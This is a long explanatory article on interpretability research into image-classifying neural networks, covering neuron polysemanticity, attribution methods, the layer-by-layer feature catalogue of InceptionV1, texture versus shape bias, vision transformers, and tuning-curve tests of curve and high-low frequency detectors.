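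The program worked mainly between classes that the network already tends to confuse. Between such classes, 6.9% of the natural patches caused the intended mistake in at least half of the photographs, compared with only one in 1,000 when the starting class was clothing and the target was a traffic object. All three atlas examples also involve closely related classes. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) reports no evidence that feature visualisation could suggest a useful patch for making a network mistake Indian elephants for African elephants, even though these classes are related.

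### Whether a neuron keeps one meaning

Olah and his co-authors had two doubts about their displays. The first was that a semantic dictionary shows the same picture for a channel in every photograph, which is misleading if the channel responds to different things in different photographs. They knew that many of GoogLeNet's neurons respond to more than one thing, such as those that respond to both cats and cars.

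A semantic dictionary for a photograph of a dog could misleadingly show a ski slope for the ResNet-50 neuron that responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dog-like animals. Sorting entries by activation strength does not prevent this, because an activation can be large compared with those of other channels and still be in the middle of its own channel's range.

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) describes another neuron that responds to several things: apples, sports and net-like patterns. The method clusters the images that most excite the neuron and turns each cluster into its own direction. It drops clusters of fewer than five images, which removes the three images with nets. The pictures synthesised for the two remaining directions resemble their separate categories more closely than the picture synthesised for the neuron does.

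*PURE* (2024) separates a neuron's different meanings according to which lower-level units made it fire, on the grounds that a layer's activations also depend on everything else in the image. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) splits the channel inside the network, so that ordinary feature visualisation works on each part.

So the assumption behind the semantic dictionary is false for some neurons, and the dictionary doesn't show which ones. This problem affects grids and atlases less, because they make each picture from all the channels together. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the fur or wheel detectors active at the same position help determine which of the two appears in the picture.

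### Attribution between distant layers

The other doubt, whether attribution can be trusted at all, does not apply between mixed5b and the class scores. There the network only averages each channel and takes a weighted sum, so the gradient stays the same as an activation falls to zero, and multiplying the two gives the activation's exact contribution to the score. Fel and colleagues prove that the rule reaches the highest possible score on three standard measures of faithfulness in this last step, and *ConSim* (2025) uses it partly for that reason. The baseball-like feature appears in the mixed5b atlas for "great white shark", so the success of that prediction is little evidence about attribution from earlier layers.

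In layers further from the output, the gradient can change as a neuron's activation changes. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes two ways in which the rule then fails. The first is saturation. Suppose a neuron's activation is *y* = 2 and the score is the smaller of *y* and 1. The score has stopped rising, so the gradient is 0 and the rule gives the neuron no credit, although removing the neuron would lower the score from 1 to 0. The second is overshoot, where the rule gives too much credit. If the score is max(0, *y* − 1) and *y* = 1.1, the gradient is 1 and the rule credits the neuron with 1.1, although the score is only 0.1.

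Their alternative, conductance, adds up the gradient along the way from a black image to the photograph. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that it amounts to

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

where α runs from 0 for the black image to 1 for the photograph. In the two examples this gives 1 and 0.1, which are the right answers. But if a score rises only when two detectors are active together, the credit that each receives still depends on which of them becomes active first along the way.

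Dhamdhere and colleagues tested both rules on GoogLeNet with 100 photographs. They switched off highly ranked channels one at a time and recorded how far the predicted class's score fell. Activation times gradient had a correlation of 0.92 with the fall, conductance 0.79 and activation alone 0.07. They consider the 0.92 partly an artefact, because switching off one channel is much like measuring a gradient. The result is still reassuring for a reader of these displays, since the rule is supposed to estimate the effect of losing one detector. However, a single figure covers the layers from mixed3a to mixed5b, so it does not show whether the estimates get worse with distance.

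Conductance did better at finding channels that characterise a class. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell five classes apart from a few channels. With five channels, the average accuracy was 69% for those selected using conductance and 57% for those selected using activation times gradient. With 20 channels, the gap shrank to about three percentage points.

Olah and his co-authors believed that attribution from hidden layers was more consistent than attribution to pixels, though they offered only their experience as evidence. Attribution to pixels did badly in a test by Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), described in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained networks to give a wrong label whenever a certain small patch appeared in a photograph, then tried to locate the patch with 16 attribution methods. Most did little or no better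 than a simple edge detector.

The early hidden layers seem to have a similar problem. In atlases of these layers, Carter and colleagues found that the average attributions were very small and the top classes fairly arbitrary, since a texture without its surroundings favours no class in particular. Such an atlas can still show which patterns the layer responds to, but the class names on its cells mean little.

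## Which features appear at which depth

Class names describe the early layers of InceptionV1 poorly, so Olah's group wrote its own labels. In 2020 the group published a catalogue that sorts all 1,056 channels in the first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b, into families such as curves, fur and colour contrast. These layers hold about 18% of the channels in the network's twelve main hidden layers. The group started with them because they have few channels and are close to the input, so a researcher can trace any channel back to the pixels in a few steps. The seven later layers have no comparable catalogue, only descriptions and examples.

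### How the group made the catalogue

The catalogue grew out of Chris Olah's plan to spend at least a little time on every neuron in the network. For each channel, he and his colleagues looked at an image synthesised to activate it, the photographs that activate it, the weights that build it from the layer below, and how the next layer uses it. They wrote whole articles about a few channels but spent only a few minutes on many others.

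A family is a set of channels that detect variations of one thing, often the same pattern at a dozen angles or in several colours. Olah's group describe their families as ad hoc. They suspect that some are "real" groupings, but they call others categories of convenience or say they have little confidence in them. They defend the sorting with the story that Mendeleev found the periodic table by shuffling cards with the elements written on them. Some historians doubt the story, but it illustrates how sorting can be useful before anyone has a theory.

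Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as their inputs, and found curve detectors that the survey of single channels had missed, much as chemists later found elements that filled the gaps in Mendeleev's table. This supports the curve family, because its pattern holds beyond the channels used to define it. It also means that a catalogue of channels leaves out some features.

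The labels do not all rest on independent evidence. If researchers interpret a channel partly through the channels that feed it, a wrong label in one layer can lead to a wrong label in the next. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that avoids this problem by searching, without human labels, for tuning dimensions. These are properties of a stimulus, such as its angle, that account for much of the variation in the activations of a group of channels. The method recovered the right dimensions for an artificial set of edge filters, and then for the first two layers of InceptionV1, where there was already little doubt about the families. A similar result for mixed3b would be more valuable, because the labels there depend more on judgement.

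### The first five layers

Two families make up about 85% of the channels in conv2d0, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Gabor filters respond to an edge or a few stripes at one angle. Colour-contrast detectors respond to one colour next to a nearly complementary one, such as blue next to yellow. Both families dominate the first layer of every vision network that Olah's group had examined, but in InceptionV1 they are unusually messy. The group guesses that the training signal hardly reached the first layers, because the network is older than the techniques that now make deep networks easier to train.

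In conv2d1, some channels respond to an edge at one angle, largely regardless of its exact position or which side is darker. Olah's group call them complex Gabors, after the complex cells of the visual cortex, which behave similarly. Other channels detect colour contrast across more variations than those in conv2d0 do, or respond to coarser patterns.

Detectors for simple shapes first appear in conv2d2. About a quarter of its channels respond more strongly to a single long line than to a patch of stripes. Others detect tiny curves, corners or lines that spread apart, and one detects a very tiny circle. All of these respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shape, so a short curve that touches a line detector's preferred line will partly excite it. Texture detectors also become common at this depth, and a few channels respond to one texture on one side of their receptive field and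 a different texture on the other.

The variety of features increases sharply in mixed3a, which has detectors for curves, triangles, small circles and eyes. Nine of its 256 channels detect the absence of colour. Nearly all their large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour in the region suppresses them. These channels could help the network recognise black-and-white photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet classes than in others.

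The other unexpected family responds to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and smooth, coarse patterns on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* identifies fifteen of them. This contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. When the researchers synthesised several deliberately different pictures for each channel, the contrast appeared in all of them, which makes a second, unrelated meaning less likely. Nobody in Olah's group had expected such a feature, and these channels confused them at first. This counts against the suspicion that researchers find only the categories they already have in mind.

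Boundary detectors are the most striking addition in mixed3b. Their synthesised pictures resemble those of edge or curve detectors, but boundary detectors combine several cues, including the contrast between fine and coarse detail, and mostly ignore the direction of the change. The layer also has channels for fur that parts like hair on a head, and for very small heads. Thirty of its 480 channels detect curves or shapes made from them, such as circles, spirals and S-shapes. The layer still contains simple colour detectors, as well as many channels that fit no family well. Some of these seem to partly detect an animal's body part but still respond to much else.

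Related channels in a layer also cluster in the same parallel branch. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Olah and colleagues, 2021) found that all nine colour-absence detectors of mixed3a are in its 5 × 5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 channels. All thirty curve-related channels of mixed3b are in that layer's 5 × 5 branch, which has 96 of the 480. If channels were assigned to branches at random, the chance of the first result would be below one in 100 million, and the chance of the second below one in 10²⁰.

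Filter size doesn't seem to explain this. A large filter is useful for tracing a curve, but the 5 × 5 branch specialises in colour in one of mixed3a and mixed3b and in curves in the other, even though both layers work at the same scale and have fairly similar features. Voss and colleagues suggest that specialisation reinforces itself during training, because once the first half of a branch computes something useful for curves, the second half gains more from detecting curves, and so on.

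### From mixed4a to mixed5b

The later layers are known mainly from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which shows the synthesised picture for every channel but describes only a few per layer. A pooling step before mixed4a roughly doubles the widest receptive field, and parts of objects begin to appear in that layer. In mixed4b the pictures start to include surroundings, such as trees with sky above and ground below. *Feature Visualization* recommends mixed4c as a place to start exploring the network, since it has many wheel detectors and channels that respond only to dogs on leashes.

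| Layer | Typical features | Shares or example units |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Edges at one angle, colour contrast | Together about 85% of 64 channels |
| conv2d1 | Edges in less exact positions, tolerant colour contrast | |
| conv2d2 | Long lines, tiny curves, corners, textures | Lines: about 25% of 192 |
| mixed3a | Curves, small circles, triangles | Fine against coarse detail: 15 of 256; absence of colour: 9 of 256 |
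| mixed3b | Object boundaries, fur, eyes, small heads | Curve-related shapes: 30 of 480 |
| mixed4a | Fur, dog eyes, birds, text | 143: fur; 97: several curved patterns |
| mixed4b | Buildings, trees, billiard balls | 237: car windows; 373: wheels |
| mixed4c | Wheels, palm trees, houses, leashed dogs | 447: cars |
| mixed4d | Dog snouts, primates, snake heads, plates of food | |
| mixed4e | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros | 55: cats, foxes and cars |
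| mixed5a | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights | 9: balls |
| mixed5b | Few clear themes | |

The table lists the features typical of each layer, but simpler features often continue into later layers alongside the new ones. Colour detectors with a distinct centre and surround occur in conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. Units 93, 245, 301 and 392 in mixed4a detect a contrast between fine and coarse detail, as a family of units in mixed3a does, but on a larger scale. Mixed4e still has texture detectors, but they respond to more complicated textures, such as bread, ice cream or cauliflower.

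From mixed4d onwards, more channels respond to several unrelated things. In mixed4e, some of these things look alike. One channel responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes, which are round and shallow with something in the middle. Another responds to turtle shells and to instruments with frets. A common shape is harder to find for unit 55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that there is none, because the unit's synthesised pictures show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately.

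Sparse autoencoders can extract more specific features from these middle layers too. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports features between mixed4b and mixed4d for animals that face left or right, animal faces, fluffy white dogs and dog legs. He also finds specialised branches in every layer from mixed4a to mixed4e. Voss and colleagues had only a tentative result for mixed4a because they lacked a full catalogue of that layer.

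*Feature Visualization* reports "mostly nonsensical collages" in mixed5b, the last hidden layer, and suggests that the neurons there no longer correspond to particularly meaningful ideas. A possible reason is that only averaging and a weighted sum separate this layer from the class scores. A channel can therefore be useful for many classes at once without being meaningful by itself, as long as the weighted sums give the right class scores.

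### Measures that cover whole layers

A catalogue of features depends on its compilers' judgement. Network Dissection, which automatically scores channels against labelled regions of photographs, gives a rough check on the order in which features appear across layers. When Bau and colleagues applied it to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth.

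They had human raters check the labels at every layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes. The last two columns give the share of labels that the raters accepted, counting only interpretable units, which are those whose meaning people had agreed on.

| AlexNet layer | Interpretable units | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
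| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

By these figures, the first two layers are the hardest to interpret, even though researchers can understand a first-layer filter by looking at its weights. The measure depends on whether people have words for what a unit detects. They have a common word for a lamp but not for a patch of diagonal stripes that fades towards its edges, and Bau and colleagues accept that people agree more easily about objects than about low-level patterns. The choice of words also affects which type of detector a unit counts as. People labelled one conv4 unit "windows", which makes it an object or part detector, while the program chose "chequered", which makes it a texture detector.

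The order in which features appear from layer to layer does not seem to recur during training. When Bau and colleagues tracked the fifth layer of AlexNet through training, object and part detectors began to emerge after about 10,000 steps of 256 images, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. They found no sign that units in this layer detected textures or materials before becoming object detectors.

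Researchers can compare layers at different depths, without labelling their units, by testing how well the layers work on a new task. In 2014 Jason Yosinski and colleagues split the ImageNet classes into two halves and trained a network on each. They copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the other half of the classes. The first two layers worked almost as well for the new classes as for the old ones. When they copied more layers, accuracy fell.

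Only part of the fall in accuracy is due to later features being specific to their task. Yosinski and colleagues also copied layers into a new network for the same classes, where specificity can't do any harm, and accuracy still dropped when they cut the network in the middle. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other, and training the upper ones afresh did not fully restore the fit between them. The rest of the fall, which was largest for the highest layers, is due to specialisation.

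Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed another measure in 2016, the linear probe. The researcher freezes the network, takes the activations *h_l* of layer *l*, and trains only a weight matrix *W* and constants *b* to predict the label:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(W h_l+b)$$

The accuracy of this simple classifier generally rose from layer to layer in the networks they tested. It rose because a weighted sum can extract information about the label more easily from later layers. Those layers can't contain more of that information, since each is computed entirely from the one below.

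An edge detector shows the difference. Let *r* be the weighted sum that a Gabor filter computes from the pixels, which is positive if the left side of an edge is brighter and negative if the right side is. A linear classifier that works on pixels can use *r*, but to detect an edge of either kind it would need |*r*|, which is not a weighted sum of pixels. Gabor filters in vision networks almost always come in pairs with opposite weights. After the cut at zero, the two filters of a pair give max(0, *r*) and max(0, −*r*), and

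$$|r|=\max(0,r)+\max(0,-r)$$

A linear classifier that works on the first layer's activations therefore only has to add two numbers.

Results from linear probes and transfer both fit the order in the catalogue, but they are evidence of how useful a layer is, not of what its individual channels detect. A linear classifier could work very well on a layer even if every channel responded to a mix of unrelated things. A probe can also succeed by using information that the network ignores.

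### Texture and shape

Many channels in the later layers could be responding to surfaces rather than to shapes such as eyes and wheels, which are built up from edges, curves and circles. *Feature Visualization* gives examples from layer mixed4a. The photographs don't settle whether unit 6 responds to baseballs or stripes, or whether unit 453 responds to clouds or fluffiness. Unit 143 at first looked like a detector for dogs' heads but turned out to respond mostly to fur.

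In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued that networks trained on ImageNet classify mainly by texture. They made pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always named the shape. Standard networks, including GoogLeNet, more often named the texture. The measure was

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

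where the two counts are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. The team then retrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. The retrained network mostly chose the shape. The architecture can therefore use shape perfectly well, and ordinary photographs had simply made texture the easier clue.

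Bau and colleagues' results also suggest that training affects how many texture detectors a network develops. AlexNets trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. Training without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units, also led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

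*Curve Detectors* describes ten channels in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer that respond to curves at their preferred angles despite changes in brightness, texture and colour. This is hard to explain if the channels actually respond to a texture that usually accompanies curves, as one might suspect if the network prefers texture.

The two findings are compatible because shape bias describes the network's final answer, not its hidden layers. For example, the outline of a cat might add 3 to the score for "cat", while the elephant skin adds 5 to the score for "elephant". The network answers "elephant", and the picture counts as a choice for texture. But the shape detectors still raised the score for "cat", and the network would answer "cat" if a plain grey surface replaced the skin. A network with a low shape bias may therefore still detect shape, but texture usually determines its answer when the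 two conflict.

A better objection is that curve detectors respond to the wrong sort of shape to settle the dispute. They respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, which would form a circle about 120 pixels across. The widest receptive field in mixed3b is only 91 pixels, so a channel there can respond to an arc but not to the whole circle. The pictures of Geirhos and colleagues test whether a network recognises the outline of an entire animal. A network could detect arcs well and still treat an animal as a loose collection of parts and surfaces.

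Evidence about whole shapes has to come from later layers, and there is less of it. Olah and colleagues describe a channel that responds to dogs' heads seen from different angles. Its synthesised picture has a geometry impossible for a real head. One explanation is that the optimisation has merged several views into one picture. Another is that the channel requires a snout, eyes and fur, but in almost any arrangement. Olah and colleagues suggest testing such a channel with pictures of a three-dimensional model of a dog's head to see how it responds to different poses. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would also have to scramble the parts of the head and check whether the channel still responds.

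So a classifier that prefers texture can still contain shape detectors, and InceptionV1 has them at least for local shapes. It is less clear whether InceptionV1 also has detectors for an object's overall shape, or only for the parts such an object usually has.

### Depth in vision transformers

In a convolutional network, some of the progression from small patterns to large objects is unavoidable because channels in the early layers have such small receptive fields. Vision transformers don't have this restriction, since attention can pass information between any two patches of the image from the first layer on.

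Earlier studies found that transformers use this freedom but keep much of the familiar order. In 2021 Maithra Raghu and colleagues reported that some parts of the attention mechanism gather information from the whole picture even in the lowest layers, while others concentrate on nearby patches. They also found that the activations of early and late layers resemble each other much more in a transformer than in a ResNet. When Ghiasi and colleagues synthesised pictures for transformer features in 2022, the pictures still progressed from edges and textures in early layers to recognisable objects in late ones. So receptive fields can't fully explain the order. Presumably a detector for a complicated object needs simpler results to build on, however much of the picture it covers.

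Newer models raise the question of how far this order depends on training. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues, 2025) compares five transformers that share the same architecture, ViT-B, but were trained differently. One learned to classify images from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, MAE to fill in missing patches, and SAM to outline regions in pictures. DINOv2 learned from images without labels.

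Ramtoula and colleagues used the method of Ghiasi and colleagues to synthesise pictures for randomly chosen neurons at several depths. The early neurons of all the models usually detected similar low-level patterns. The late neurons of the ImageNet-21K model, MAE and SAM seemed more sensitive to particular textures, while those of CLIP seemed more sensitive to recognisable things and those of DINOv2 to complex abstract shapes. The preference for texture therefore extends beyond convolutional networks to some, but not all, transformers.

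These impressions come from a small sample of pictures, and Ramtoula and colleagues word them cautiously. The synthesis method also needs heavy noise to produce clear pictures from transformers, so some of the differences may reflect how well its settings suit each model. The impressions would be more convincing if people could sort the pictures the same way without knowing which model each came from.

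Linear probes give evidence that doesn't depend on pictures. Ramtoula and colleagues trained them on different layers of the same five models and of a transformer with random weights. The random transformer is an important control because random weights scramble an input image but keep much of its information, which a linear classifier can still use. Only accuracy above the control's is due to what a model has learned.

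They used two tasks, estimating the distance of objects in computer-generated scenes and reading digits in photographs of house numbers. The best model and the best layer both depended on the task, and the best layer was sometimes in the middle of the network. This qualifies the earlier finding that probes do better with depth. Alain and Bengio had tested for the labels that the networks were trained to predict. Training encourages a network to make those labels easy to read at the end, but not to keep distances or digits easy to read if the training task doesn't need them.

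Bau and colleagues examined a version of AlexNet trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs. Its inputs contained no colour, and its fifth layer had almost no colour detectors, even though the network had to predict colour.

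## Measuring neurons with controlled test images

A label such as "curve detector" begins as a guess from looking at pictures. To test it, a researcher can draw what the neuron supposedly detects, change one property of the drawing in small steps, and record the activation at each step. A plot of activation against that property is called a tuning curve. Hubel and Wiesel used a similar method when they rotated a bar on a screen to find the angle at which a cell in a cat's cortex responded most strongly.

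With controlled test images, a researcher can change the angle of a curve and leave everything else alone, which is not possible in a photograph. A synthesised image shows what excites a neuron most, but not how quickly the response falls as the image changes. A tuning curve plots the response against the property being varied, so it shows this fall and also which stimuli do not excite the neuron at all.

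### Computing a tuning curve

Most stimuli have several properties, so the researcher has to decide what to do with those that are not on the plot. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) tests units in models of the mouse visual cortex with gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes. The gratings vary in orientation θ, in phase φ (where the stripes fall) and in spatial frequency *f* (how fine they are). For the orientation curve, the activation *a* is averaged over the other two:

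$$T(\theta)=\frac{1}{N_\varphi N_f}\sum_{\varphi}\sum_{f}a(\theta,\varphi,f)$$

where *N_φ* and *N_f* are the numbers of phases and frequencies. The next step is to fix the orientation with the highest average and measure the response to frequency there, and so on for phase and contrast.

An average can hide how the properties interact. A unit that responds to fine vertical stripes and to coarse horizontal ones would have two peaks on its orientation curve, although no single stripe width produces both. A heat map with one property on each axis avoids this problem, and Olah's group used such maps for curves.

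### What counts as a curve detector

Olah and colleagues define a curve detector in mixed3b as a unit that responds to a curved line or boundary with a radius of around 60 pixels, at one orientation. The orientations span a full 360 degrees, because an arch turned upside down becomes a bowl, whereas a straight line looks the same after half a turn. The definition excludes units for straight lines or sharp corners, as well as units that use curves as parts in responding to circles, spirals, S-curves, hourglass shapes or three-dimensional curvature.

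The detectors respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, and also when short lines stick out from it at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Nobody knows why the short lines help. The network may have learned this response from the spokes of wheels and the markings on clocks in the training photographs, or it may be a by-product of how the network builds the detectors.

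### Photographs from the whole range of activations

Olah's group made its most detailed measurements on unit 379, one of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. It fires in about 11% of cases across the ImageNet photographs. Before the network sets negative values to zero, the unit's value averages about −200, so it is usually well short of firing. Positive activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger.

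The group drew random image crops from every part of this range. Curves at the preferred orientation gave the strongest activations, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned gave weak ones. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and from some curves about 45 degrees off. Curves turned further than that gave the most negative values. The unit therefore behaves consistently across the range, unlike the ResNet-50 neuron that responds strongly to snow and weakly to dog-like animals.

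Nick Cammarata, a member of the group, then sampled an equal number of crops from each 100-unit band of activation, more than 800 in all. Without seeing their activations, he sorted them by eye into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves that faced another way. The labels matched different levels of activation well, and crops that made the neuron fire strongly almost always contained a suitable curve.

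Sampling each activation band equally hides how rare strong activations are. Once the group weighted the bands by their true frequency, most of the images that Cammarata had labelled as curves were ones that activated the unit weakly or not at all. The unit may miss many curves, but a small labelling error could also produce this result. If Cammarata had wrongly seen a curve in just 1% of the images that leave the unit silent, those mistakes would make up almost 0.9% of all images and could easily outnumber the clear curves. The group therefore did not report what share of all curves the unit detects.

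Instead, it weighted each activation *a* by its size as well as its probability *p*(*a*), which gives the activation's contribution to the unit's average output:

$$\mathbb{E}[a]=\sum_a a\,p(a)$$

By this measure, ten images with an activation of 1,000 count as much as 1,000 images with an activation of 10. Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of the total.

The remaining 45% is for images that Cammarata had put in the other two groups. Olah's group attributes this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. The researchers traced the activations back to the channels of mixed3a and synthesised pictures of what had contributed, which showed that many of the supposedly unrelated images contained faint curves. Cammarata had also looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages and could no longer distinguish faint curves from illusions.

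The explanation is plausible, but the check is not independent. The pictures come from channels in the same network that respond to curves and lines, so they would probably look curved even if a person saw no curve in the photograph. A better check would have been to have several people label the crops blind and compare their answers.

### Drawn curves and angles

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recounts how researchers used synthesised images and photographs to find neurons that seemed to respond to curves, then tested those neurons with drawings. Olah's group drew curves at many orientations and curvatures and plotted each neuron's activation as a heat map. The best drawings raised activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The drawings contained no clocks, wheels or fur, so none of these is needed to activate the neurons. Further drawings confirmed that colour,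 and whether the shape was filled in, made little difference.

On the heat map, the region of high activation is roughly a triangle, because a detector responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. An arc of length *L* on a circle of radius *r* turns through *L*/*r* radians, so an arc 90 pixels long turns through about 86 degrees at a radius of 60 pixels but only 29 degrees at a radius of 180. A tighter arc contains more directions, up to all of them in a full circle, so it is more likely to include the one that excites the detector.

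At the other end of the scale, the detectors respond partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. This may be because a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, but the detectors might also respond to anything that runs in the right direction. To test this, the group drew angles made of two straight lines. Activation rose when either line matched the direction of the preferred curve, and was highest when the whole angle most resembled that curve. The group then rounded the corner in stages. Each rounder version activated the neurons more, so they respond to roundness as well as direction.

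The heat maps also contain thin wisps where a change in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see shifts the activation by several standard deviations. The group found the same fragility in the edge detectors of conv2d1. A tuning curve may therefore look smooth only because the researcher tested few points or averaged over many drawings.

### Rotated photographs and radial plots

Drawings allow full control but look little like the images the network learned from, so the group also took photographs that excite one curve detector, rotated them, and recorded all ten detectors at once. Each detector's response peaked around its preferred orientation and fell off on either side, and as one detector stopped firing, another started. If unit 379 detected clocks, there would be no reason for a rotated clock to excite the next unit in the family.

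A radial tuning plot shows the responses of a whole family of neurons around a circle. The angle is the orientation of the curve, and the distance from the centre is the activation. Each neuron appears as a lobe that points towards its preferred orientation, and a narrow lobe means that the neuron is selective. A second, smaller lobe on the opposite side means that the neuron also responds weakly to the same curve turned by 180 degrees, which Olah's group calls an echo. The curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a have echoes, but those in mixed3b do not. Gaps between the lobes mark orientations that the family covers poorly. The plot for mixed3b has such gaps, and the extra curve detectors that Gorton found help to fill them.

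A plot of a unit's response to flat curves at different orientations can be accurate and still suggest the wrong label, because the unit may detect some other property. In such a plot, unit 406 of mixed4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles, which that label doesn't explain. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so it is better described as a detector for tilted circles.

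Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, came across a clearer case in AlexNet. They used 51 simple white shapes at up to eight rotations each, 362 images in all, which an earlier study had shown to monkeys. To each unit's responses they fitted a model with two bell curves, one for the curvature *c* of a piece of outline and one for its angular position α around the shape's centre:

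$$R\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\alpha-\mu_\alpha)^2}{2\sigma_\alpha^2}\right)$$

The means μ give the preferred curvature and position, and the widths σ show how selective the unit is. For unit 113 in the second convolutional layer, the model's predictions correlated with the actual responses at 0.78. The fit described a sharp point at the upper left, and the eight shapes that excited the unit most all had one there.

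In photographs, the unit responded most to lines at one angle, a simpler feature than a pointed outline. The test shapes it favoured had long edges leading to the point, and it was probably responding to those edges. A detector for pointed outlines should also have kept favouring the same shapes when they were moved. With the shapes 13 pixels to the left of centre, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum, but the correlation with its responses at the centre was close to zero. The model fitted well because every long edge in the stimulus set belonged to a closed shape.

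### A feature nobody had predicted

Researchers can use the same method to test mixed3a's fifteen high-low frequency detectors, which Olah's group had not expected to find. These neurons respond to fine detail (high frequency), such as the weave of a cloth, on one side of the receptive field and smooth, gradual change (low frequency) on the other.

According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the photographs that excite these neurons include the mesh of a microphone and the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, both against blurred backgrounds. Others show brushed metal next to a shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. These objects have little in common, so the neurons probably aren't responding to particular objects, but the photographs alone cannot rule out a response to other differences between the two sides, such as brightness.

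To isolate the frequency contrast, the researchers drew images with a fine wave pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the whole image and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each detector responded only within a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. Because these images contain only wave patterns, the result supports the label much better than the photographs do. Varying the ratio also checked that the preferred orientation did not depend on one particular pair of patterns.

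This contrast can show where an object ends and a blurred background begins. It helps most when the two have similar colours, because an edge or colour detector would respond weakly there. These neurons supply one piece of evidence to the boundary detectors in the next layer, but they are not boundary detectors themselves, because they also respond to the watermark, where the frequency changes without any object boundary. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from this family, eight help to detect boundaries.

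Unit 345 of mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries, receives strong excitation from detectors for fine-to-smooth changes in both directions. Other connections are inhibitory and can signal to a later neuron that an object continues across a possible boundary.

### Seven arguments for one label

Olah and colleagues group the evidence on curve detectors into seven arguments. The first four concern how the neurons respond to images, and the last three concern their weights. Each argument weakens a different rival explanation, listed in the last column.

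| Argument | Finding | Rival explanation it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Synthesised images | Optimisation reliably produces curves | The neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves |
| 2. Photographs | Strong responses come from curves at the expected orientation | Curves matter only in artificial images |
| 3. Drawn curves | The neuron responds near one orientation on various backgrounds, and not strongly to lines or corners | The neuron responds to a texture, an object or any edge |
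| 4. Rotated photographs | As one detector stops firing, the next starts | Each neuron in the family detects something different |
| 5. Weights from earlier layers | The weights amount to a method for finding curves | The neuron has a second major cause |
| 6. Weights to later layers | Detectors for circles, spirals and similar shapes use the response | The network treats the response as a sign of something else |
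| 7. Weights set by hand | A handmade version behaves much like the original | The many small, unexplained weights do most of the work |

The arguments differ in strength. The first is weaker than it looks, because penalties and random shifts also shape a synthesised image. The third is better evidence of a cause, because the researcher decides what changes. The fifth and sixth depend on the labels of the neurons in neighbouring layers. For the seventh, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared how the handmade and original neurons responded to drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. The responses could still differ for photographs, where the small weights may have more influence.

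Olah and colleagues conclude only that any other stimuli that make the neurons fire must be rare or cause weaker activations. The second possibility deserves more attention because weak activations are by far the most common. Optimisation is of little help here, since it searches for stimuli that cause strong activations. Drawings help only if someone has thought of the right thing to draw. The 45% of unit 379's output that Cammarata's labels did not connect with curves is therefore the largest gap in the case. It may consist entirely of faint curves, but the seven arguments do not prove this, nor do they measure how much the network's final answer depends on these neurons.

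### Stimuli that are hard to draw

Curves suit this method because a few numbers describe them completely. To make test images of a dog's head, a researcher would have to choose the breed, pose, ear length, fur and lighting, and then draw them all convincingly. Olah and colleagues say that the seven arguments also work for high-low frequency detectors with some adjustment, but that several of them take a lot of effort for more abstract features.

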